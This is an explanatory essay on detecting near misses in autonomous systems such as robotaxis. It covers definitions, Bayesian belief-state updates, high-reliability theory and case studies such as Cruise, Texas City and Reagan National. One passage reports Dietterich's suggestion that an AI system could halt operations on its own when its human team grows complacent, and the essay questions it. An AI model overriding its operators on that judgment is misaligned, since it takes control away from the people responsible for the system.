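# Near misses in autonomous systems: how to detect them and how they differ from anomalies

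## What near misses and anomalies are, and how a system tracks its own state

A near miss is an event that almost ended in failure. An anomaly is an observation that has low probability under a model of normal operation. Airlines, nuclear plants, chemical works and hospitals have long collected near misses to learn what could go wrong, relying mainly on people to notice and report them. An autonomous system, such as a driverless taxi or a software agent, often works with nobody watching closely. Software then has to pick out the events that need review, which it can do only from a model of what was happening at the time.

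Thomas Dietterich's *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* (2025) describes a driverless car that has to keep at least two metres away from pedestrians, cyclists and stationary obstacles. A pedestrian sees the car coming and jumps clear. The car's software checks the measured distances against the rule and registers no problem. Suppose the car is a robotaxi, the pedestrian had one foot off the kerb before jumping back, and the smallest distance in the log is 2.4 metres. The robotaxi has touched nobody and has not braked. If the pedestrian had been looking at a phone, the car would have broken the two-metre rule and might well have hit them.

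Outsiders are unlikely to learn of a near miss. In *A Crash Course for Robotaxis*, Bauranov (2026) reports that the US federal crash-reporting order for automated vehicles doesn't cover near misses, and that operators who want to share them have no confidential, penalty-free system for doing so. American pilots have had such a system since 1976.

### Failures, barriers and anomalies

Whether an event came close to failure depends on what counts as failure, which somebody has to define beforehand. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), who review methods for testing autonomous systems, assume a written specification of the desired behaviour and treat any violation of it as a failure. In terms of states, a system fails when it enters a state that its designers have declared unacceptable, such as contact between a car and a person or an unauthorised change to a database. The state includes everything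 about the system and its surroundings that affects what happens next, such as positions, speeds, the wetness of the road, the condition of the brakes and the pedestrian's intention to cross. If the specification requires a car to stay two metres from pedestrians, a pass at 1.5 metres is a failure. If it prohibits only contact, the same pass is at most a near miss, and the two metres serve as a safety margin, a buffer between normal operation and a known hazard.

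A failure mode is a particular way a system can fail. By Bauranov's account, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in October 2023. The robotaxi braked but ran her over. Its software did not detect her under the car, and the robotaxi began to pull over, dragging her 20 feet. Eight months later, a car from Cruise's rival Waymo hooked a metal barrier while turning, also tried to pull over, and scraped five parked vehicles. The companies and the damage differed, but the failure mode was much the same, since both cars drove on after a collision.

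A failure mode can exist long before it causes a failure. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, describes how skilled pilots almost lost control of their aircraft in the wake turbulence of a Boeing 757. They were following at the prescribed distance, just as the robotaxi kept its two metres. Analysts at the pilots' reporting system noticed the pattern, but the data did not reach the right officials at the Federal Aviation Administration, and the agency took no corrective action until after several accidents.

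A barrier often keeps a near miss from becoming a failure. Sklet (2006), in *Safety barriers*, uses the word only for means that somebody planned, at least partly, to reduce risk, such as a process shutdown, a leak test, or a deluge system that puts out a fire. By this definition, the pedestrian's jump is not a barrier. For near misses, it is more useful to count anything that can stop a developing event from becoming a failure, whether or not somebody planned it. The jump ended the event, and anyone who leaves it out of the analysis will wrongly credit the car. Sklet's definition is broader in one respect, since it also covers means of limiting the damage afterwards, such as escape routes, which come too late to produce a near miss.

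The definition of an anomaly doesn't mention failure. A brass band crossing the road at midnight is an anomaly for a robotaxi whose model is based on ordinary traffic, even if the car stops forty metres away. The robotaxi's near miss need not involve any anomaly, because a person who stands at the kerb and stays on the pavement until the car has passed is an ordinary sight. Usage varies between industries, however. *Near-miss management systems and observability-in-depth* (Gnoni and Saleh, 2017) quotes NASA's definition of an accident precursor as an anomaly that signals the potential for something worse, where "anomaly" means any off-nominal occurrence or condition. A reviewer who applied that definition to the robotaxi's log would overlook the near miss, because every entry looks nominal.

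### Three definitions of a near miss

Woodier, Burnett and Sampson (2024), in *Updating Eindhoven*, asked health professionals, regulators and representatives of other high-reliability industries what features a near miss has, and found no clear agreement.

Workplace-safety programmes commonly ask whether a slight shift in time or position would have turned a harmless event into an injury or damage. Tamuz uses almost the same test for what she calls near accidents, which could have caused harm "under slightly different circumstances". The robotaxi passes this test because a jump half a second later is a slight shift in time, and the test does not require a malfunction in the car. A heavy load that slips from a crane and lands where nobody happens to be standing also qualifies. "Slight" has no fixed scale, however, so two reviewers can reasonably disagree about the same event. *Designing Incident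 Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) omits even this qualification, defining near misses as events that could have resulted in harm but did not, without specifying how near the harm had to be.

The US National Academy of Engineering's *The Accident Precursors Project* (2004) uses a different term, accident precursor, for the "conditions, events, and sequences that precede and lead up to accidents". A single equipment failure, operator error or earthquake can be a precursor. If a mechanic finds during an overnight check that a robotaxi's emergency brake doesn't work, that is a precursor, even though no dangerous event has begun and a half-second change in timing would not have hurt anyone. The committee of safety experts chose this broad definition deliberately. It acknowledged that a low threshold can swamp a reporting system with false alarms, but a high or overly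 exact one misses serious events that nobody anticipated. It added that a precise definition may be impossible for new or immature technologies. Robotaxis and software agents are plausible examples.

The National Academy of Engineering's *A Note on Definitions* (2004) describes a near miss as an almost complete progression of events that one more event would have turned into an accident. It calls a near miss "a particularly severe precursor" and asks participants not to use "near miss" and "precursor" interchangeably.

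Gnoni and Saleh make that notion of completeness more systematic. They define an accident as the end of a sequence that starts with an off-nominal event and passes through increasingly hazardous states. Any sequence that stops early is a precursor, and one that stops close to the end is a near miss. Saleh, Saltmarsh and colleagues (2013), in *Accident precursors, near misses, and warning signs*, had earlier given formal definitions using discrete event systems, a type of model in which a system moves between separate states one event at a time. The sequence-based definition adds a sense of degree that the other two lack. If one pedestrian steps off the kerb when the car is sixty metres away and another when it is six, the sequence has gone further in the second case. But a sequence has to start with an off-nominal event, and the robotaxi's log contains none, so somebody must first recognise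 the pedestrian's step off the kerb as the beginning of an accident.

Gnoni and Saleh, however, advise companies not to apply this strict definition when they collect reports, but to gather adverse conditions along with events and filter afterwards. They cite a study of the chemical industry in which 68 percent of respondents found it unclear what counted as a near miss, and they attribute the confusion to definitions that include only events. Under such definitions, a worker who sees loose scaffolding or a corroded valve does not report it, because nothing has happened yet. Their approach is sensible for forms that people fill in, but software that searches a log needs a narrower target, and a program can at least try to compute closeness to failure. Under this narrower definition, the dead emergency brake is a latent condition that makes later events more dangerous. It becomes part of a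 near miss only when a car needs the brake and avoids a crash without it.

### Stopped by a designed barrier or by luck

If the pedestrian had frozen and the robotaxi's emergency brake had stopped the car half a metre short, the gap would have been smaller than in the original event. That outcome would still be more reassuring about the car, because engineers built the brake for this purpose and it will be there on the next trip. The original event depended on the pedestrian jumping, and a small child or a person with headphones might not have managed that.

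Official definitions treat this difference inconsistently. *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors*, a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), first defines a near miss as an event that caused no injury "only because of chance" and then also allows for early detection. The VA National Center for Patient Safety, which serves the hospitals for American veterans, includes both chance and timely intervention from the start. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, include only chance, so a stop by the emergency brake would arguably not be a near miss.

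There is some evidence that the difference is more than a matter of wording. Kessels-Habraken, Van der Schaaf and colleagues (2010), in *Defining near misses*, analysed how staff had handled 143 errors on four units of two Dutch hospitals. The handling differed significantly between errors that reached the patient and errors that did not, because staff had detected the latter and taken successful countermeasures. This difference did not depend on whether the patient came to harm. Hospital wards differ greatly from city streets, but by the same reasoning the robotaxi's pass belongs with the errors that reached the patient. Gnoni and Saleh conclude that when there are many reports, whether chance or a proper barrier stopped the event should help decide which ones to investigate first.

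Many events fall in between. Van Steen (2026) points out that an attack on a computer network may fail after breaching only some of the barriers. The harmless outcome then hides how much of the defence was lost. The pedestrian's jump is another example. Most adults will jump if a car comes at them, so the reflex is a somewhat reliable barrier, unlike the empty ground under the crane. For the designer, the jump is still luck, because nobody specified it or can maintain it.

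People also disagree about what a lucky escape means. Dillon's *Close encounters* summarises research on hurricanes and other natural hazards, which found that people who saw an escape as a sign of resilience were less likely to prepare for the next hazard than people who didn't see it that way. A log entry that amounts to "no problem" encourages people to see the escape as a sign of resilience.

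### The belief state and its update

To detect any of these events, software must estimate the situation from sensors that never capture all of it. Cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, can locate a person at the kerb but cannot measure whether that person intends to cross. Dietterich's *What High-Reliability Human Organizations can Teach Us about Robust Artificial Intelligence* describes the standard solution, in which the system assigns a probability to each state it might be in and repeatedly updates these probabilities. This probability distribution is called the belief state, a technical term that does not imply the system thinks.

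Write sₜ for the state at time t, and P(sₜ) for the belief state before the latest sensor reading. When an observation oₜ arrives, Bayes' rule gives the revised belief:

P(sₜ | oₜ) ∝ P(oₜ | sₜ) · P(sₜ)

The factor P(oₜ | sₜ) is the sensor model, the probability of getting the reading oₜ if the state were sₜ. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". After multiplying, the system rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

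Some invented numbers show the effect. Suppose the pedestrian is either about to step out or going to stay put, and the robotaxi's belief that they will step out is 5 percent. The camera software then detects the person leaning towards the road. It detects a lean in 80 percent of people who are about to step out and 10 percent of those who stay. The products are 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 for stepping out and 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095 for staying. Dividing 0.04 by the sum, 0.135, gives about 0.30, so one reading has raised the belief from 5 to 30 percent. Staying put is still more likely, because far more people wait than step out and some of them lean anyway. A second such reading would raise the belief to 77 percent if its errors were independent of the first.

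Next the system chooses an action aₜ, such as braking or holding its speed, and predicts the state that will follow:

P(sₜ₊₁ | oₜ, aₜ) = Σ P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) · P(sₜ | oₜ)

The sum runs over all possible current states sₜ. The new factor, P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), is the dynamics model, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. Suppose the next state of interest is a pedestrian in the lane with the car too close to stop, and that if the car holds its speed, the probability of this state is 50 percent when the person is about to step out and 0.1 percent when the person is staying put. The prediction is then 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.001 × 0.70, or about 15 percent. If braking cuts both probabilities to a tenth, the prediction falls to 1.5 percent. A planner can run this calculation for every available action before choosing one. The prediction for the chosen action becomes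 the starting belief for the next reading.

Real systems track far more than two possibilities and cannot list them all, so they use approximations such as the Kalman filter, which in its basic form summarises the belief state as a bell curve, or the particle filter, which represents it by a large set of sampled guesses. Dietterich gives this part of the problem an A because its methods are mature. The results still depend on how accurate the two models are. If the robotaxi's sensor model wrongly gave people who stay put a 60 percent chance of leaning, the same reading would raise the belief from 5 to just under 7 percent, and the car might well hold its speed. A state missing from the model is worse, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability that starts at zero. Whatever the cause in its software, the Cruise robotaxi moved off as if a person could not be under it.

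Even a perfect tracker would not report the near miss. Once the pedestrian has jumped back, new readings place them on the pavement with near certainty, and the belief state again describes an ordinary street. The cycle yields probabilities for the current state and the next one, but it doesn't mark any state as strange or bad. To flag an anomaly, the system needs a measure of surprise, a score for how improbable the latest observation was under the prediction, which it can calculate from the two models it already has. To detect a near miss, it needs a definition of failure, which sensor data can't provide. Somebody has to mark certain states as unacceptable or, as Dietterich does, give every state a utility, a number for how good or bad it is. Software needs these labels or utilities to calculate how close the robotaxi came to a bad state, including one it would have entered if the pedestrian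 had not jumped.

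## Why high-reliability theory reads a near miss as a sign of an unseen failure mode

A reviewer who has found the robotaxi's near miss still has to decide what it shows. It might be a coincidence that will never recur, or the first visible sign of a fault in how the car predicts what pedestrians will do. High-reliability theory, a body of research on organisations that run dangerous technology with very few accidents, favours the second explanation. People who want autonomous systems to look for their own near misses have borrowed this idea.

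### Carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear plant

High-reliability theory began as a reply to the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant that serious accidents are inevitable, or "normal", in certain technologies. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) summarises his reasoning. In an interactively complex system, the parts affect one another in ways nobody can fully predict. In a tightly coupled system, trouble spreads before people have time to understand it. In a system with both properties, some combination of small faults will eventually overwhelm the operators, and backup devices may make matters worse by adding complexity.

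A group at the University of California, Berkeley, began by studying organisations that had rarely failed despite many opportunities to do so. In *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Roberts recalls that she, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin, soon joined by Karl Weick, chose three: the US Navy's Nimitz-class aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. They started with a one-day workshop aboard the carrier USS Carl Vinson, then relied on close observation, because formal interviews and questionnaires only work for researchers who already know roughly what is going on. Under an early test, an organisation counted as high-reliability if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and had not.

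On the carriers, a second crew member watched what the first one did, and in an emergency, decisions moved to whoever had the expertise, regardless of rank. In 1999 Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld condensed such observations into five habits: preoccupation with failure, reluctance to simplify, sensitivity to current operations, commitment to resilience, and a loose structure that lets problems reach the right expert. Near misses belong mainly to preoccupation with failure. According to the summary of the 1999 paper in The Field Guide's *Organizing for High Reliability*, people in these organisations treat any near miss as evidence about the health of the whole system.

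### The argument inside "preoccupation with failure"

High-reliability organisations are preoccupied with failure. *Organizing for Reliable Work*, a summary of their five habits from the Finnish transport agency Traficom, describes staff who assume that each day will be a bad one. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) gives the reasoning behind this habit. These organisations believe that their systems have failure modes they have not yet observed. Such failure modes are rare, so experience cannot teach anyone how to handle them. The organisations therefore study near misses as well as every known failure, and take an absence of failures as a sign that they aren't looking hard enough.

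The belief that systems have unobserved failure modes is hard to dispute. Weick and Sutcliffe (2007) write in *Managing the Unexpected* that the best high-reliability organisations know they have neither experienced nor deduced every way their system can fail. Leveson and colleagues give an example of what deduction can miss. As the Mars Polar Lander descended in 1999, the deployment of its legs produced a brief spurious signal. Its software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air. The legs, software and engines all worked as specified, and testing any one of them alone would not have found the failure mode because it lay in their interaction.

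Failures are also too few to learn from. Tamuz points out that investigators in aviation and nuclear power examine each accident in great detail, but have so few cases that they struggle to tell a precursor from a coincidence. Such industries can't rely on trial and error to become safer either, and Roberts quotes the fear that "the first error will be the last trial".

The argument depends mainly on a further assumption, that near misses and failures have the same causes. Tamuz traces this assumption to a 1931 book on industrial accidents by H. W. Heinrich, and finds it well established among nuclear and chemical engineers, who have long supposed that only chance separates a near accident from an accident. If they are right, every near miss comes from the same process that will eventually produce an accident, but near misses are far more frequent and do far less harm. Some cases fit this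 assumption well. For example, reports to the American pilots' system showed that even drinking coffee in the cockpit could dangerously distract a crew, and regulators responded with "sterile cockpit" rules.

The further an event stops from an accident, the fewer of the accident's causes it contains. Carl Macrae, writing in *Risk&Regulation*'s *Special Issue on Close Calls, Near Misses and Early Warnings* (2010), describes a Boeing 747 that drifted off the runway centreline in fog at Heathrow in 1989 and cleared a hotel by about 12 feet as its crew abandoned the landing. Whatever put the aircraft over the hotel would have been a cause of the crash. Macrae then quotes a typical modern report, in which three flights with similar numbers leave the same station at similar times and cause confusion over call signs. He suggests calling such events "distant-misses". Several more things would have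 to go wrong before the muddled call signs led to a collision, and none of them appear in the report.

Weick and Sutcliffe treat any lapse, not only a near miss, as a symptom. Their main example is the Cerro Grande fire of May 2000, which began as a planned burn of 300 acres in New Mexico and destroyed 235 homes. In the preceding two weeks, four planned burns nearby had escaped their boundaries. On the first night the crew could not put out the inner edge of their control line, and by midnight exhaustion had reduced them to six people. Each of these signs was weak, and so was the response to it. The account is persuasive, but Weick and Sutcliffe wrote it knowing how the fire ended. Other crews have presumably become exhausted during burns that stayed within their lines, and a reader would need to know how many to judge whether exhaustion predicts an escape.

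### Counting near misses in AI systems

Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, applied high-reliability theory to AI because every AI system works inside some human organisation, and he thinks the two together must be highly reliable wherever errors could be catastrophic. He wants AI systems to monitor their own behaviour, their human colleagues and their surroundings for anomalies, near misses and unexpected side effects. He would also keep AI out of settings where no organisation could be reliable enough. In 15 deployments of face recognition at public events, the South Wales police caught 234 wanted people and received 2,451 false alarms. Officers with time to check each match might cope with that many false alarms, but an officer with a body camera facing someone believed to be armed could not.

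In his 2025 talk on safety-critical systems, Dietterich treats safety as a control problem. The "controller" is the people who build, operate and regulate the system, and the disturbances include budget cuts as well as unfamiliar environments. A controller needs measurements, so he draws on the 1999 paper to propose two performance indicators, the number of anomalies detected and the number of near misses detected, as evidence of novel failure modes before they cause harm. He is less hopeful about general-purpose AI, which has no defined range of operating conditions, changes constantly, and has what he calls a poorly developed controller.

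Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) raise a similar concern about users in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*. They argue that each satisfactory exchange with an AI system makes the people who are supposed to be checking it rely on it a little more, and that severe failures may be too rare to bring that reliance back to the level the system warrants. They call the gap between actual and warranted reliance "calibration debt", and present it as a perspective, without measuring its size.

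A count of near misses is hard to interpret because a high number can be a good sign. The Field Guide cites a 1996 study by Amy Edmondson in which better-led nursing units reported more errors because their staff felt able to be open. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) reports the same pattern in Peter Madsen's research on two decades of in-flight anomalies on unmanned NASA missions. People were less likely to report near misses when the agency's safety climate was poor. An organisation that rewards a falling count may only discourage people from reporting.

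When software logs its own near misses, nobody needs the courage to report them, and Tamuz agrees that automatic surveillance gives steadier counts than voluntary reports. It also gives less information about why an event happened. The Federal Aviation Administration's computers applied exact definitions of a loss of separation between aircraft and mostly detected conditions that everybody already knew about. Controllers once did not report a near miss over La Guardia Airport because it did not meet the formal definition of an operational error. This is a problem for Dietterich's proposal, because he wants to discover failure modes that designers did not think of, and a detector built around the hazards they did think of will reliably count those hazards.

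### What a single near miss is worth

Whether such counts predict failures is a matter for statistical tests, but Bayes' rule can show how much one near miss ought to change a reviewer's mind. All the numbers that follow are invented. Suppose the reviewer thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a robotaxi fleet has a hidden failure mode. If it does, then in any 1,000 missions the hidden mode causes a near miss with probability 0.3 and an accident with probability 0.01. If it doesn't, known causes still produce a near miss with probability 0.02, and there are no accidents. The fleet completes 1,000 missions and has one near miss:

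P(hidden mode | near miss) = (0.05 × 0.3) / (0.05 × 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.02) = 0.015 / 0.034 ≈ 0.44

The probability has risen from 5 percent to about 44. Now suppose the reviewer knows only that the 1,000 missions passed without an accident:

P(hidden mode | no accident) = (0.05 × 0.99) / (0.05 × 0.99 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 0.0495

That is 4.95 percent, almost the same as the starting figure. The fleet would need about 165,000 accident-free missions to lower it to 1 percent. An accident would show that the failure mode exists, since nothing else can cause one in this example, but the first accident would take 100,000 missions on average, compared with only about 3,300 for the first near miss.

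The size of the jump depends on how much more likely a near miss is with the hidden mode than without it, which here is fifteen times (0.3 against 0.02). If known causes produced near misses with probability 0.15, the same event would raise the reviewer's estimate only to 9.5 percent, and at 0.3 it would not change the estimate at all. People step off kerbs all day, so a robotaxi record that says only "a near miss with a pedestrian" isn't much evidence of a hidden fault. It is rarer for the car to hold its speed when the person already has a foot in the road, and a reviewer who records that detail has stronger evidence of a fault in the car's predictions.

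The calculation gives less support to the theorists' advice about quiet periods. If the reviewer watches for near misses as well as accidents and sees neither in 1,000 missions, the probability falls to about 3.6 percent. In this model, a quiet period is mildly reassuring and can never be a warning. It can be a warning only if the reviewer also considers that the monitoring may have broken down. If a fleet usually logs twenty minor near misses a month and suddenly logs none, a failed sensor or a demoralised safety team is a more likely explanation than a month without near misses. When accidents are rare, the reviewer can learn almost nothing from their absence. A lack of near misses is alarming only if the reviewer had reason to expect some.

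### The barrier that held

An engineer could object that the calculation leaves out the fact that something prevented an accident in every near miss. If an emergency brake has worked in all ten of the dangerous situations where it was needed, its designers have reason to be pleased.

The answer depends on two unknown quantities, the rate at which dangerous events arise and the probability that the barrier fails when one does. If learning about one reveals nothing about the other, the expected accident rate is the product of their averages. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the reviewer describes the event rate by a Gamma distribution with parameters 1 and 10, a standard way to express uncertainty about a rate. Its average is 1/10, or 0.1 events per unit of exposure, where a unit might be a thousand hours of driving. Suppose the reviewer also describes the probability that the barrier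 fails by a Beta distribution with parameters 1 and 9, a standard way to express uncertainty about a probability. Its average is 1/(1 + 9), also 0.1. The expected accident rate is then 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 per unit.

The fleet now runs for 10 units and has n near misses and no accidents. The rules for updating these distributions are simple. The near misses add n to the first Gamma parameter, the exposure adds 10 to the second, and the barrier's n successes add n to the second Beta parameter. The new expectation is:

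expected accident rate = (1 + n)/20 × 1/(10 + n)

| | Expected event rate | Expected chance that the barrier fails | Expected accident rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beforehand | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| After no near misses | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| After one near miss | 0.10 | 0.091 | 0.009 |
| After ten near misses | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.0275 |

The engineer is right about the barrier, since ten successes halve the estimated chance that it will fail. But the estimated rate of dangerous events has grown more than fivefold, so the expected accident rate has nearly tripled. The reviewer expected one near miss in 10 units, so a single one would leave the fleet looking very slightly safer than before. It would still look less safe than a fleet that had none. Near misses should therefore worry people to the extent that they exceed the number expected, which is a weaker claim than the high-reliability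 theorists make.

Near misses can also lower the expected accident rate. Suppose a long record has already fixed the event rate, so that the Gamma parameters are 100 and 1,000. The average is still 0.1, but ten more near misses hardly shift it, and the expected accident rate falls from 0.01 to about 0.005. Near misses raise the expected accident rate for people who know less about how often danger arises than about how well the barrier works, and lower it for people who know more. With an unobserved failure mode, people nearly always know less about how often danger arises, since nobody can have a record of how often an unknown thing happens.

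The model also assumes that the barrier has a single fixed failure probability, which is more realistic for a brake than for a pedestrian jumping out of the way. Ten alert adults jumping clear is little evidence that a child would. If the reviewer doesn't count lucky escapes as evidence that the barrier works, and keeps its failure probability at 0.1, ten near misses raise the expected accident rate to 0.055, twice the figure in the table.

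### People who take a near miss for a success

Even a reviewer with sound evidence may draw the wrong lesson from it. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had ended in a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated managers with near misses similarly to successful ones, and rated both significantly differently from managers whose missions had failed. In a second set of studies, people who knew of an earlier near miss chose a riskier option than people who did not, because the situation felt less dangerous to them.

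Dillon and Tinsley considered Bayesian updating as an explanation for these participants' responses. Their analysis suggests that people felt safer without necessarily lowering the probability they would assign to a failure. If so, participants were not doing the calculation above, even roughly, and their responses can't be defended on the engineer's grounds that a barrier that held is some evidence that it works. Dillon and Tinsley speculate that the feeling of safety comes from quick association with a good outcome, while the probability comes from deliberate reasoning.

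The effect depends on how the near miss looks. Tinsley and colleagues extended the work to settings such as hurricanes and an oil rig in the path of a storm. According to Dillon, this research distinguished "vulnerable" near misses, which look like disasters that almost happened, from "resilient" ones, which look like disasters that people avoided. People are more likely to protect themselves after a vulnerable near miss, even when the facts about the hazard are identical. Dillon believes this is because they imagine worse consequences, since their estimates of likelihood do not seem to change.

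*Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) describes two later experiments that looked for the reason. Participants faced an imagined hurricane threat. Those who had heard about an earlier near miss without any damage were less likely to take precautions than those who had heard nothing or those whose near miss came with vivid negative details. Differences in optimism accounted for the difference in precautions, while appetite for risk was the same in every group. Imagined hurricanes are unlike a safety team's daily work, but the results from NASA staff in the 2008 study suggest that professional experience offers limited protection against this effect.

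Engineers could word the robotaxi's log entry as "collision likely if the pedestrian had not jumped" or as "minimum distance 2.4 metres, no violation". If the experimental results apply here, people who read the first version will be more inclined to act than people who read the second.

### Reagan National and Texas City

On 29 January 2025, a US Army helicopter and a regional passenger jet collided over the Potomac River as the jet approached Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The US National Transportation Safety Board then reviewed data recorded before the accident. In its preliminary report that March, it counted 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a commercial aeroplane and a helicopter near the airport came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. On 85 of them, the aircraft were less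 than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The airport handled about 944,000 commercial flights in that time, so encounters within the wider limits happened about once every 62 flights and those within the narrower limits about once every 11,000.

A helicopter route ran beneath the approach to one of the runways. The Board calculated that a helicopter at the route's maximum altitude could come within 75 feet of a landing aeroplane. This was an unobserved failure mode in the strict sense, because the arrangement existed for years before it produced a collision. An encounter that happens once in 62 flights soon seems normal, and all 15,214 encounters ended well, the same condition under which Dillon and Tinsley's participants felt safe. The 85 closer encounters were a better signal, but someone had to separate them from the rest.

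The sociologist Andrew Hopkins describes a similar history in *Risk&Regulation*. In March 2005 operators at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower, which released a cloud of petrol vapour that exploded and killed 15 people. The same tower had released vapour at or near ground level six times in the previous ten years, and any of those clouds could have exploded if it had met an ignition source. The company investigated each release but never questioned the design that kept producing them. Nobody at the refinery had recognised the releases as a sequence, so investigators had to piece it together from scattered sources after the explosion. The site had hundreds of unintended gas releases and fires every year, and six from one tower stand out only when someone sorts the incidents by where they occurred.

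Recognizing the close calls might not have been enough to prevent the explosion. Hopkins shows that managers' pay depended on profits and on injury statistics, which mostly record slips and falls. Six years before the explosion, BP had ordered a 25 percent cut in operating costs. An automatic cut-out on the column, or a flare to burn off escaping vapour, would have prevented the accident, but the refinery wasn't going to pay for either, so in Hopkins's view there was little point in attending to close calls.

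In both cases the near misses shared their causes with the accident, as the high-reliability argument requires. But investigators found these near misses by working backwards from the accident. That method does not find a refinery tower that leaked six times without exploding, or an airport that had just as many close encounters but no collision.

### Accidents that give no usable warning

Perrow's theory implies that for some accidents there is nothing useful to find beforehand. John Downer, in the same issue of the magazine, illustrates this with Three Mile Island. Moisture from a blocked filter tripped the valves that controlled the flow of cooling water. The backup valves were closed, and a tag hanging from a switch covered the control room light that should have shown this. A relief valve then malfunctioned while its own indicator gave a false reading. Plants have blocked filters and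 misplaced tags all the time, and no analyst could have known that these particular ones were about to coincide. An analyst would learn little about the next accident from a near miss with one such combination, because the next accident would come from a different one.

Downer extends the point to accidents with simpler causes. Engineers sometimes hold false beliefs, and because testing can never make a belief certain, they will discover some of these errors only when something breaks.

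The high-reliability theorists answer that people can change how complex and how tightly coupled a system is. In the Field Guide's summary, the 1999 paper argues that close attention makes complexity easier to understand and gives operators chances to interrupt a process that would otherwise run on. Leveson and colleagues dispute Perrow's evidence. He placed nuclear weapons and aircraft in his most dangerous category and manufacturing in the safest. Yet no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident and airliners rarely crash, while refineries and chemical plants, which count as manufacturing, often have accidents. Downer notes that even Perrow thought most accidents with engineering causes come from predictable failures at points already known to be critical. Near misses can still give warning of those accidents.

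In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) reject almost entirely the idea of the unforeseeable disaster. They find that before Bhopal, Challenger and other disasters, people usually knew about the hazards but organisations failed to act. They see the same conditions in the AI industry, where developers test models against benchmarks although a whole system can cause harm even when every component works. Their proposed remedies include critical self-evaluation after near misses.

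If they are right, that somewhat weakens both Perrow's pessimism and the claim that near misses reveal failure modes nobody has seen. Analysts at the pilots' reporting system had seen the wake turbulence behind the Boeing 757. Texas City's process safety manager understood close calls very well but had little access to the site manager. In such cases, the near misses came from failure modes that were unknown mainly to the people with the authority to fix them.

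### Doubts about the evidence

The political scientist Scott Sagan collected near misses in the handling of American nuclear weapons and took them as support for Perrow. Leveson and colleagues observe that a reader could take the same collection as proof of good luck or of effective defences. The Gamma and Beta distributions above express this disagreement in numbers, which suggests that stories alone cannot settle it. Settling it also requires an estimate of how often dangerous events arise and some knowledge of what stopped them. Sagan also warned, as Tamuz notes, that layers of protection can hide danger signals. If a robotaxi's backup system corrects the main one, the car will seem to drive perfectly until both fail together, unless its engineers log every correction.

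Leveson and colleagues are equally critical of the high-reliability school. They object that reliability and safety are different properties, since a chemical plant can reliably produce chemicals while it poisons its neighbours. They also object that the Berkeley researchers picked organisations with good records and credited those records to the habits they found there, without showing that organisations with poor records lacked the same habits. The organisations were also unusual in that, by La Porte's own account, their staff knew almost everything technical about what they were doing and their technology was stable. On an aircraft carrier in peacetime, the captain could cancel flights in bad weather with few consequences.

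The theorists developed their ideas about unseen failure modes in places that should have had relatively few of them. A fleet run by AI software that changes every few weeks will have more, so the 5 percent in the example may be too low and a near miss may matter more than it did at Diablo Canyon. But each update can remove old failure modes and introduce new ones, so the evidence from a near miss goes out of date faster.

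Leveson and colleagues also see a problem with the freedom that high-reliability organisations give to people on the spot. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier may abort a landing, which works because there is little other traffic and an aborted landing nearly always leads to a safe state. At busy airports, pilots who aborted landings have come too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. Dietterich's suggestion that an AI system should be able to halt operations when its human team grows complacent has the same problem. Pulling over is usually safe for a robotaxi, but the Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet while doing so.

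Hopkins complains that researchers have never agreed on what a high-reliability organisation is. Roberts replies with a list of criteria that Rochlin drew up in 1993. Among other things, such an organisation must stay reliable to be allowed to operate at all, cannot easily trade safety for capacity, and avoids learning its main tasks by trial and error. She concedes, though, that most studies start from organisations the researchers already believe to be reliable, and regrets that the label has become a marketing term. *High reliability organizations* (2019) leaves open whether the ideal is "more chimera than reality".

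These objections weaken the case for studying near misses less than they weaken high-reliability theory, since the case doesn't require that aircraft carriers owe their safety to their habits or that anyone can define the class of organizations they belong to. It does require that near misses share causes with the failures people fear, and that someone knows how many near misses to expect when nothing is wrong. The Berkeley researchers' case studies established neither for autonomous systems.

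## Detecting near misses around known hazards with safety margins

The simplest rule for counting near misses covers hazards that the designers already know about. In what Dietterich calls the "known hazards" case, engineers define the hazardous states during design, put a safety margin around each, and fit sensors that detect when the system enters a margin. His examples are coming too close to another object and extreme steering or braking.

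### From a list of hazards to a log entry

The list of hazards comes from ordinary safety engineering. Engineers define the conditions in which the system has to operate, divide them into scenarios and look for what could go wrong in each. For a robotaxi in a residential district, the list might include hitting a pedestrian, hitting a parked car and stopping on a railway line.

They then describe each hazard as a set of states that software can recognise. For example, "hitting a pedestrian" becomes a gap of zero between the outlines of the car and a person. They set the margin around these states in metres, seconds or whatever unit suits the hazard. The unit determines which sensors are needed. A margin in metres requires only positions, a margin in seconds also requires speeds, and a margin around hard braking requires little more than an accelerometer.

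Finally, the software logs each time the system enters a margin and leaves it without a failure. A useful log entry records how far the system went into the margin, how long it stayed there and what brought it out, since an emergency brake stopping the system and a pedestrian jumping out of the way require different responses.
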